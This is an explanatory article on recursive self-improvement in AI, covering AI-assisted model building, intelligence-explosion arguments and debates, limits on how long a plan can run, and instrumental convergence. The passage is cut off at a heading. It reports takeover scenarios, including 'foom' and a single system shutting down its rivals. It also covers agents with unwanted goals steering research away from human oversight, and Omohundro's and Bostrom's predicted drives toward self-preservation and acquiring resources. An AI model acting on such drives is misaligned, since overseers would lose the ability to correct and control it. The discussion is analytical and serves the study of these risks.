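# Recursive self-improvement in AI: whether it can accelerate, and how far its plans and subsystems could reach

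## What is recursive self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which an AI system helps build a better AI system, which is then better at helping to build the next one. Computer scientists began discussing it as a thought experiment in the 1960s. It became practical in the 2020s, when AI companies began using their own models for much of the coding and experimenting that goes into the next ones. Nobody knows how far this process can go or what kind of system it would produce, and people disagree partly because they use the term for different things.

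### How companies build a model, and where AI helps

The leading AI systems of 2026 are built around language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, a program feeds the network an enormous amount of text, has it repeatedly guess the next fragment of a word, and adjusts the weights to make its guesses slightly better. After trillions of guesses, the model has learned a great deal of language, fact and code. AI already helps to prepare this text and writes some of it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes language models filtering training data on a massive scale, work that used to need human judgement. Transformer's *When AI starts writing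 itself* reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5, its researcher Sébastien Bubeck described a loop in which one model helps to generate the data that trains the next.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks in practice environments, such as a broken program with tests that pass once the bug is fixed. The training program then adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. AI can build the environments and mark the answers. One company employee at the workshop had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new environments, far more than one person could have written.

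Developing a new model takes a long run of experiments. A researcher tries an idea, such as a different mix of data or a change to the learning rule, at small scale and uses it in the main training run only if it works. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts this work into six phases, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. OpenAI's researchers now use agents, models that carry out many steps on their own with tools, for every kind of research activity, but high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of what the agents write. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, similarly reports that the company's Claude models can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals.

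All of this uses computing power, which a company has to divide between testing ideas (experiment compute), the main training run and serving its customers. AI can get more out of the chips a company already has. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has a language model vary programs and keeps the variants that score best. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, the engineer Schmid recounts that AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel, a small routine that runs directly on the chip, by 23%. The kernel is used to train Google's Gemini models, the same family that AlphaEvolve runs on.

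Even a fully trained model only turns text into more text. To repair real software, it needs a scaffold (also called a harness), which is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure to follow. The scaffold is ordinary code, so a model that can write code can edit it. This makes the scaffold a good example of what "recursive" adds to "self-improvement".

### Getting better, and getting better at improving

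Suppose a coding agent that fixes bugs can rewrite its own scaffold. It often fails because it declares a repair finished without checking, so it adds a rule to the scaffold that it must run the tests first. It now fixes more bugs, which is ordinary self-improvement.

The agent can then edit its scaffold again. A scaffold is code, so running tests may well help the agent edit scaffolds too. If it does, the second edit will be better than any the original agent would have made, and the process has become recursive. If the agent had instead added a list of common date-format errors, it would also have fixed more bugs, but it would have been no better at editing scaffolds.

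Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of the technical research, put this into a formula:

*X*ₖ₊₁ = *I*ₖ(*X*ₖ; Φₖ)

*k* counts the rounds, *X* is the thing that changes (the scaffold, in the example), and Φ is the feedback, such as the list of failed repairs. *I* is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes changes, tests them and decides which to keep. In plain self-improvement *X* gets better from round to round while *I* stays the same, whereas in recursive self-improvement *I* gets better as well. The coding agent is a convenient example because it uses the same programming skill to do its tasks and to rewrite its scaffold. An agent that rewrote its scaffold to translate poetry better wouldn't necessarily become a better programmer.

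A rising score is therefore weak evidence of recursion because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a fixed improver can produce a long series of better agents. A fairer test would give the old and new agents the same scaffold and budget, and compare how much each improves the scaffold. Some systems have passed tests of this general kind. Another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), reports that systems have, in limited settings, improved the way they produce later updates.

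### Rival definitions

In its loosest usage, recursive self-improvement (RSI) includes almost any contribution AI makes to improving AI. Schmid calls a model that improves the code that trains the model "the recursive loop in a single sentence", and says RSI doesn't require a better model, since an agent can improve the scaffold around a model without changing its weights. Toner and colleagues use the term "AI R&D automation" for an equally broad category, any use of AI that accelerates AI research and development, and treat full automation as its most extreme form.

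Others use the term only for that extreme. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), published in November 2026, gives RSI as the usual name for full automation with no human intervention. Anthropic likewise uses it to mean a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Fortune (2026) uses a slightly looser definition, "with little human intervention". The newsletter Turing Post instead defines RSI by what is improved, and counts only improvements to the model-building process itself, which would exclude most agents that tinker with their prompts and tools.

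A third usage includes acceleration in the definition. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2015) describes a true RSI system as one that would not be subject to diminishing returns and whose improvements would become more substantial over time.

Whether RSI already exists depends on the definition. It has been under way for some time under the loose definition, but "we are not there yet" under Anthropic's, and it is unknown whether RSI can exist under Yampolskiy's. From here on, RSI means a process in which AI helps build better AI and thereby gets better at helping. This definition requires a closed loop but does not specify how much of the work people do or whether progress speeds up. The coding agent qualifies even if an engineer approves every edit, as long as its edits make it better at editing. A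 company that only buys more chips does not qualify. Yampolskiy also excludes that case, because under his definition a system would have to engineer a faster kind of memory, not just buy more of the kind it has.

The word "self" is used loosely here. The next model is often a new network with new weights, so the improvement happens across a series of systems rather than within one. People may also do part of the work, and Yampolskiy calls this "indirect" recursive improvement.

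### What a system can improve

The coding agent can work on itself at several depths:

- Outputs and memory. The agent rereads a repair, finds a mistake and corrects it. The gain ends with the task unless the agent saves a note that it can use next time.
- The scaffold. The agent adds a tool or changes its procedure, and every later task benefits while the weights stay as they were. The AI researcher Lilian Weng (2026) expects many such improvements to move into the model itself eventually, though not the need to specify goals and context.
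- The weights. Successful repairs become training examples. Liu and colleagues describe a method named STaR, in which a model writes out its reasoning, a filter selects examples, and further training on the selection changes the model.
- The training method. The agent finds a better learning rule, network design or way of producing practice tasks, and any later model trained that way inherits the gain.
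- The chips. Toner and colleagues include the design and manufacture of better hardware in AI research and development, so far as it serves to improve AI.

Changes lower on the list tend to affect more of the later systems and take longer. An agent can revise an answer in seconds, whereas a new chip takes years to design and manufacture. The generation time, which is the time needed to complete the loop once, therefore depends heavily on which part of the system is improving.

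### What "open-ended" means

Improvement is open-ended if nobody has fixed a ceiling or a final task in advance. Most of what is called self-improvement is not open-ended. For example, Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold to about 52-fold between May 2025 and April 2026. This is a large gain in skill, but the task is closed because the code has some fastest possible version on given hardware. Anthropic also notes that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement.

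The coding agent would reach the same limit if it kept editing its scaffold against one set of 500 bugs. Once it fixes all 500, its score cannot rise further. Well before that, the agent may start to fit the quirks of those bugs, so that its score rises but its skill at other repairs does not improve.

Applying a program to itself does not remove the limit either. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs run faster. It might speed up its own code by 20% the first time, 3% the second, and not at all after a few more rounds. The gains stop because the program only removes inefficiencies it can already find.

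An open-ended process needs new tasks as the old ones run out, and a way to tell which changes are worth keeping. Researchers have made some progress on supplying new tasks. In Absolute Zero, one of the systems that Liu and colleagues survey, a model invents reasoning problems and checks them by running code. But a process with no limit set in advance may still have one. In *Self-Improving AI*, the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall (2007) gave a simple example. Suppose people can build an AI that is their equal, and that AI can build another equal. It doesn't follow that either could improve itself without limit.

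### From thought experiment to company plan

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed building a program like a child's mind and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and foresaw an "intelligence explosion". Similar ideas from Marvin Minsky and John von Neumann appeared in print the following year.

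Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made the idea more definite in a section on "seed AI" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). LessWrong's *Seed AI*, an entry in the online forum's reference pages, defines the term as a general AI that starts with modest intelligence and raises it by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help. The idea centred on a single program designed from the start to understand itself. A companion entry, LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement*, lists neural networks among the designs for which self-improvement would be harder.

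The self-improvement that AI companies now talk about still involves neural networks, whose weights nobody can read line by line and rewrite as they would a program. But agents can read and rewrite the training code, the data and the scaffold, and they mostly work on these. In February 2026 OpenAI said that its model GPT-5.3-Codex had helped to engineer itself. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), discusses this claim. Anthropic published its essay on recursive self-improvement (RSI) in June. By September OpenAI was reporting on its "progress toward RSI", but conceded that it did not yet know how to reach full RSI safely.

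Jang's *Underdetermination at the frontier* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that a model that autonomously builds its successor may be only one or two years away, while it quotes Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis as saying that it "remains to be seen" whether the self-improvement loop can run without a human.

### Three claims to keep apart

Arguments about RSI often slide between three claims that need separate evidence.

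One claim is that AI speeds up AI research. This is about productivity, and it doesn't imply that research will keep accelerating. If a coding agent lets a team do two days' work in one, the team may double its pace and then stay there. OpenAI and Anthropic both say their research has sped up.

A stronger claim is that progress keeps getting faster with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips. This requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner, even as the easy improvements run out. Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, treat whether progress will accelerate as a question for economic models. Experts brought together by Toner and colleagues reached no consensus on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or level off. Wu and colleagues conclude that existing studies do not yet establish reliably accelerating self-improvement.

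The remaining claim is about what goals the resulting system pursues and how far ahead they reach. A coding agent could become extremely good at rewriting its scaffold and still only fix the bug it was given, then stop. Ordinary training, without any self-improvement, might also produce a system with aims reaching decades ahead. Several participants in the workshop raised the further, more speculative risk that unwanted goals might emerge by accident in training or be cultivated by malicious actors. Automation matters to this risk mainly because it reduces human oversight, which could let agents with such goals steer the research process towards those goals.

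## Why might self-improvement lead to an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI capabilities that AI itself drives. The argument that recursive self-improvement (RSI) would cause one goes back to Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good took only a few lines over it. In full, the reasoning runs:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
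2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design a better machine than people can.
4. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
5. Its successor can do the same, and so on, until machines have left human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". But lines 1 to 4 lead to only one improvement. Line 5 also requires each gain in intelligence to improve design ability enough to produce the next gain. Good left this assumption implicit, and much of the later debate is about whether it holds.

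### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spelled the step out. Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI.
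2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

"Soon" means within decades, and each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops a system from using its ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

Chalmers argues that AI is possible because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. AI+ should follow because people can usually extend the method that gave them AI. If a learning algorithm produces a system with human-level intelligence, a better algorithm should produce a more intelligent one. Copying a human brain into a computer would be an exception, since improving the copy would only make it more like the original brain.

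The step to AI++ repeats Good's argument, which Chalmers supports with a "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a system that is 10% more intelligent than they are. If the thesis holds, that system can build one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and after 49 generations the newest system is more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who started. The argument only needs the thesis to hold for long enough in one kind of system that people can build.

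Calling a system "10% more intelligent" assumes a scale of intelligence, and the argument for an explosion depends on which scale is used. Systems that score 10, 100 and 1,000 on one scale score 1, 2 and 3 on a logarithmic scale, where the explosion looks like steady progress. Chalmers therefore requires a scale that fits ordinary judgements of intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* challenges the idea of ranking all intelligent beings on a single scale, since even the most capable AI may fail at tasks that look obvious.

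Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on general intelligence. It needs only an ability that can be used to create systems with more of that same ability. Programming is one example, because a good programmer can write a program that programs even better. Other abilities then improve only if they correlate with programming ability, so a system could become an extraordinary programmer but improve much less at solving social problems.

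### Endless improvement can have a ceiling

Even if every generation improves on the last, the total gain can stay small. The table compares three series of gains, measured in units of the first gain.

| Gains, generation by generation | Total after 4 | Total after 10 | Total after 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 … | 4 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … | 2.08 | 2.93 | 5.19 | none |
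| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 … | 1.88 | 1.998 | just under 2 | 2 |

In all three cases, each system builds a better one, as Good's argument requires. When the gains halve each generation, their total approaches 2 but never exceeds it. The gains in the middle row also shrink, but their total has no ceiling, although it takes more than 12,000 generations to reach 10. In an example from Chalmers, a 10% improvement leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, and the system levels off about 21% above its starting point.

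Generation times that keep halving can also favour an explosion. Chalmers quotes an argument that Yudkowsky made in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years of researchers' work, and the researchers are AIs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If each generation is also 10% more intelligent, intelligence goes to infinity within those four years. This finite-time singularity is a property of the equation and is physically impossible. Faster generations also do not raise a ceiling on intelligence. If the gains and the generation times both halve each generation, the system reaches its limit of 2 in four years and stays there.

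Whether an explosion follows therefore depends on whether the gains shrink, and how. Chalmers thinks a 10% increase in ability would probably bring breakthroughs worth more than 10%. His example is Alan Turing, who was only modestly better at design than an average person but could design a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds this weak support. Turing worked at the very start of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make, so his case is weak evidence about the fiftieth round of improvement. Thorstad also objects that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent and still unable to design a computer. Both criticisms seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis as a plausible guess about early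 generations.

### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats the same gap as a question about returns on investment. An AI can use its thinking to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which let it do more or better thinking. The return that matters is the cognitive work it gets back relative to the work it puts in.

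Yudkowsky illustrates the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. Physicists use *k* for the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces this way. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes.

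The neutron level grew so slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, as the fragments of split atoms decayed. If *k* had been 1.0006 without these delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Delays matter for AI too, since new software is ready far sooner than new chips. Yudkowsky notes that an investment returning 100-fold in a year is far worse than one returning 1.001-fold in an hour, if the investor can keep reinvesting. The hourly return compounds to more than 6,000-fold in a year.

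Yudkowsky sketches three possible outcomes:

- Fizzle (*k* below 1). Returns might grow only with the logarithm of the effort. In base 10, 1,000 units of work would then buy an improvement of 3. Adding those 3 units to the original 1,000 would raise the improvement to about 3.001, and further rounds would add almost nothing.
- Combustion (*k* slightly above 1). AI gradually takes over more of the economy's thinking, and growth speeds up everywhere. No single system contributes more than a small part.
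- Explosion (*k* well above 1, with quick reinvestment). One AI makes large gains by rewriting its software and acquiring existing hardware, and becomes far more capable than people before it needs new factories.

The reactor is an illustration, not evidence that AI would behave like uranium. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate beforehand which layer of uranium bricks would start the reaction, but nobody can do that calculation for AI. An AI may also look for ways around an obstacle, which uranium cannot do when someone inserts a control rod, and this difference favours an explosion.

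Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence that *k* could be high. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus*, a much earlier relative, to *Homo erectus*. If intelligence became much harder to improve as it rose, each step towards modern humans should have taken far longer than the one before. Brain size instead grew at a steady or slightly increasing rate. Natural selection produced this growth blindly and slowly, from outside the minds it was improving. A gene that gives a 3% advantage takes about 875 generations to spread through half a million individuals. Yudkowsky argues that progress should speed up if a mind applies its own growing intelligence to improving itself.

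One objection is that selection for intelligence may have become much stronger as our ancestors used their brains more, which could hide falling returns. Yudkowsky replies that mutations with very small benefits usually die out, so evolution would have stalled if the benefit of each one had fallen far. He allows a partial exception if people competed for the cleverest mates, since a tiny gain in intelligence could then have brought a disproportionate reproductive advantage.

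The argument gives some reason to doubt that intelligence becomes drastically harder to improve up to the human level, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens above that level. Yudkowsky answers that there is no known reason for the difficulty to jump at the human level, and that people's poor mental arithmetic and reasoning errors suggest plenty of room for improvement. That is fair, but room for improvement is compatible with all three outcomes.

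### Could one project race ahead?

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias, mostly about whether a single project could get far ahead of all the others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They used "foom" to mean a sudden, local intelligence explosion. As Haggstrom (2013) summarises the scenario, within weeks or even hours an AI might go from being slightly better than people to being able to take over the world.

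Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that builds tools for building better tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can take over most industries. Few investors would believe such a plan, but Hanson thought one real team had come close to trying it. In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

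Yudkowsky replied that the key factor is how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve its next round of work. Engelbart's tools helped people without changing their brains, whereas an AI could improve the system that does its thinking. Yudkowsky later added that a lead also depends on how easily others can copy advances. China can grow faster than Australia because it can easily import knowledge that others have already produced, so leading countries rarely get far ahead. Chimpanzees could not import human genes, and humans pulled far ahead of them. If AI projects keep their methods secret, or build systems too different to share improvements, a seven-day lead could become a very large one.

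The way companies now build models fits Hanson's picture fairly well, since the gains come from many separate improvements to data, practice tasks, chips and scaffolds. But a company that runs thousands of agents might have much of the community it needs inside its own data centres.

Hanson still considers foom unlikely. *What are reasonable AI fears (2023)* quotes him as putting the scenario at well under 1%, because it needs an advance that is sudden, broadly useful and secret for a long time, which are each rare and even rarer together. In *Foom Update* he writes that foom is not impossible, but that recent AI systems have not made it look more likely. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he would like to see more work on examples of single innovations that greatly improved performance.

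These arguments are compatible with a fast, widely shared acceleration. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson as expecting that, at some point in the next few centuries, the world economy may begin to double every few months instead of every fifteen years. Most people would call that explosive, but Hanson objects only to the idea that one project would achieve it alone.

### Objections to any explosion

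François Chollet, who created the AI library Keras, made a broader objection in a 2017 essay titled "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that intelligence is always adapted to a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long, and children who grow up without human culture don't develop human abilities. He also pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. Chollet thought that civilisation as a whole improves itself through books, computers and institutions, at a roughly linear pace, and that AI would join this process without transforming it. Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

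*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) draws a related distinction between an individual's intelligence and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things like technology. If most human progress has come from techne, a more intelligent machine would not automatically gain the techne of a whole civilisation.

Yudkowsky agrees that a mind needs some experience of its environment, but denies that this means it needs a lot of experience or must gather it slowly. People had built up their knowledge of the board game Go over many generations, and AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, surpassed it after three days of playing against itself. He also argues that differences between exceptional people and everyone else reveal little about what a very different mind could do, because all humans have nearly the same kind of brain. Similarly,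 studying the cleverest chimpanzee would not reveal that humans can build rockets.

The Go example shows that a machine can sometimes do without human culture. But a game has exact rules and an immediate result, whereas AI research often depends on slow and expensive experiments. Yudkowsky makes some allowance for this, guessing that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times faster might speed up progress by only about 50 times. Even a much smaller speed-up would be hard to reconcile with Chollet's view that brains were never a significant bottleneck. Chollet's argument is a better reason to expect delays than to rule out an explosion.

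Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who predict an intelligence explosion. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is 1,000 times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad considers such claims so implausible at the outset that they need very strong evidence, and a period of rapid growth is not enough. A well-known 1960 model of world population fitted past population growth and projected an infinite number of people by 2026, but growth slowed.

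Supporters can reply that whether an intelligence explosion looks implausible depends on what it is compared with. Yudkowsky complains that people who forecast from past cases each choose different ones. Ray Kurzweil, a futurist, compares AI to the steady improvement of computer chips, Hanson compares it to the arrival of farming and industry, and a sceptic compares it to failed prophecies of a new world. This disagreement weakens any confident starting estimate, including a very low one, but evidence for sustained growth is still missing.

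Thorstad's main direct argument against an intelligence explosion is that good ideas become harder to find. US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold. Bottlenecks also limit progress, since a process can go only as fast as its slowest necessary part.

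But chips kept improving at their usual pace through that eighteen-fold decline, because companies spent far more on research. In an intelligence explosion, AI itself would supply the extra research effort. The outcome then depends on whether this effort grows faster than ideas get harder to find, a condition that growth models can make precise.

Thorstad also argues that enormous growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in Elo ratings for chess and Go. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the Elo scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating means an exponential rise in those odds. The problem with scales that Chalmers noticed therefore also applies to this sceptical argument.

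Thorstad rejects even a gradual intelligence explosion if it means AI becoming many orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He does not rule out a shorter burst, which could still matter a great deal, and he grants that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten progress "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge".

### What depends on the argument

An AI system can be dangerous without having improved itself. *The Singularity Overview and Framework (2012)* separates the "explosion thesis" from the "unfriendliness thesis", and one can accept either alone. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky calls RSI "only one input" into how fast capabilities grow, and points out that Go programs improved very quickly without anything he would call a self-improving AI. If a company reached the same level of capability by buying more chips and hiring more researchers, the resulting system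 could have the same harmful goals. An explosion could also turn out well if the resulting system had good goals.

The speed and spread of an intelligence explosion would affect how much time people have to respond and how power is distributed. Developers can study one generation's failures before building the next if the process is slow, but they might have only days if it is sudden. A local explosion could let one system shut down its rivals, so the outcome would depend on that system's goals alone. A widely shared explosion would leave many systems in competition, but people could still fall behind because they cannot install better algorithms in their own brains.

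Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to an explosion is motivation. People might decide not to build AI+, or an AI+ might conclude that creating a more intelligent successor is against its own interests. A single system that strongly valued creating such successors might be enough to overcome this obstacle if it came first, but other AI+ systems might be able to stop it if it came later.

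## Why would a self-improving system plan further ahead and build subsystems?

An AI system that becomes more capable can usually carry out longer plans, but its goals need not extend any further into the future. Its planning horizon, which is how far ahead it considers the consequences of its choices, depends on its goals as well as its skill.

### How reliability limits the length of a plan

Suppose a plan has *n* steps and the system gets each one right with probability *p*. If a single mistake ruins the plan, and mistakes are equally likely at every step whatever happened before, the plan succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. Setting this to one half gives the length of plan that the system completes half the time:

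*n* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 gives the length it completes four times out of five.

| Reliability per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

A system that makes a tenth as many errors can carry out a plan about ten times as long. Yet a rise in reliability from 99% to 99.9% per step would hardly show in a test of single steps. For this reason, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Small gains in reliability could therefore let a self-improving system carry out much longer plans, although the last errors may be the hardest to remove.

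Sinha and colleagues also tested how well models carry out a long task when they don't need to make their own plan. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a steady 99% accuracy per turn would have stayed above 50% for about 69 turns.

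Accuracy fell partly because mistakes led to more mistakes. When the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with wrong ones, it made more errors later. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason before answering did not. The reasoning version of GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single response with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Those are 2025 models and the task is artificial, so the ranking matters less than the finding that errors are not independent.

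Real tasks fit the formula only roughly. Across 10,664 runs in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), success fell geometrically as tasks got longer, and results at 8 steps were a poor guide to how bad they would be at 32. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents face a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person. If so, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time, as in the table. But Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that they were only a quarter to a sixth as long, so requiring high reliability shortens the tasks an agent can complete by more than the formula predicts.

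Ord has since concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot settle this, because the same curve would appear if every task had a constant risk but some tasks were harder than others. Zhao also ran four experiments on two open models and found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate even on the first steps, which were identical in both versions. This is another reason not to calculate a system's reach from its score on short tasks.

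### What error correction changes

The formula also assumes that nobody catches a mistake. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed how much difference checking can make. The test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99% of moves right should fail after about 100.

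Their system makes a separate call to a model for each move and shows it only what that move requires. It keeps asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If the samples are independent and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the right answer wins with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

At *p* = 0.99, a lead of three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a million, which leaves only a one-in-three chance of finishing the puzzle. A lead of four cuts the error rate to about one in 100 million and raises the chance of finishing to 99%. Each extra vote of lead allows a plan about 99 times longer, so on these assumptions very long plans need only slightly more checking than long ones. The system completed the puzzle without an error, using fairly small models.

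Voting does not help when most of the samples make the same mistake. The puzzle also has a known solution, and the researchers defined the steps in advance. In a real project, working out the steps is much of the job, and a bad decision in the first month may not show until the tenth. Turchin (2018) notes in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* that uncertainty about the outside world also accumulates quickly. Careful execution cannot remove that uncertainty, though a system can revise its plan as events unfold.

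### How far ahead an aim reaches

In reinforcement learning, a discount factor, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards matter to an agent. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now counts for γᵗ of its full value. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 35% and one 100 steps away for almost nothing. The weights on all future steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), called the effective horizon, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond the horizon still count a little.

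An agent's planning horizon determines whether self-improvement is worth the time. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step, but could instead spend ten steps improving itself, earning nothing, and then earn 2 points per step. With a discount factor of γ per step, starting work at once is worth 1/(1 − γ), and improving first is worth 2γ¹⁰/(1 − γ).

| γ | Effective horizon | Value of working at once | Value of improving first |
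|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 10 | 7.0 |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 20 | 23.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 100 | 180.9 |

Spending ten steps on improvement to double later earnings is worthwhile when γ¹⁰ is more than one half, where γ is the discount factor. That requires an effective horizon of at least about 15 steps. If the ten steps raised earnings by only 10%, the horizon would have to be at least about 105 steps. With a deadline and no discounting, doubling earnings is worthwhile only if the agent has more than 20 steps left when it starts improving.

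A long horizon can also make an agent improve itself for too long. If every further ten steps doubled its earnings again, an agent that gained from the first round would gain from each additional round, so it would never start work. Turchin calls this the "optimization trap", which would eventually end if the gains shrank. Turchin also points out that a system racing against a rival may prefer a small, predictable improvement to a large one that takes time.

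### Why most goals might favour more ability and resources

What the points are for makes no difference in the example. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, argued that self-improving systems would tend towards efficiency, self-preservation, acquiring resources and creativity. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, added that goal-seeking systems would have a drive to improve themselves. By "drive" he meant a tendency that is present unless designers explicitly counteract it.

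Bostrom (2012) divided the argument into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system might have calculating the digits of pi as its only final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. The pi calculator would produce more digits if it kept running, kept its goal, became more intelligent, developed better technology and obtained more energy and materials. It would not have to value any of these for their own sake. Bostrom compares them to filing a tax return, which most people have good reason to do but nobody has an urge to do.

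Even a modest goal can have this effect. A system that has to make 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that there really are 32, if doing so had no downside and it had nothing better to do.

Bostrom also gives exceptions. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. Intelligence takes time and storage, and a system with access to good advice may not need much of its own. Competitors may already hold the resources, and a system that discounts the future heavily has little reason to invest. Bostrom's case for self-preservation starts from a goal "that extends some way into the future". He therefore predicts what a system with long-term aims would do, but not whether self-improvement would produce such aims.

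### The power-seeking theorem

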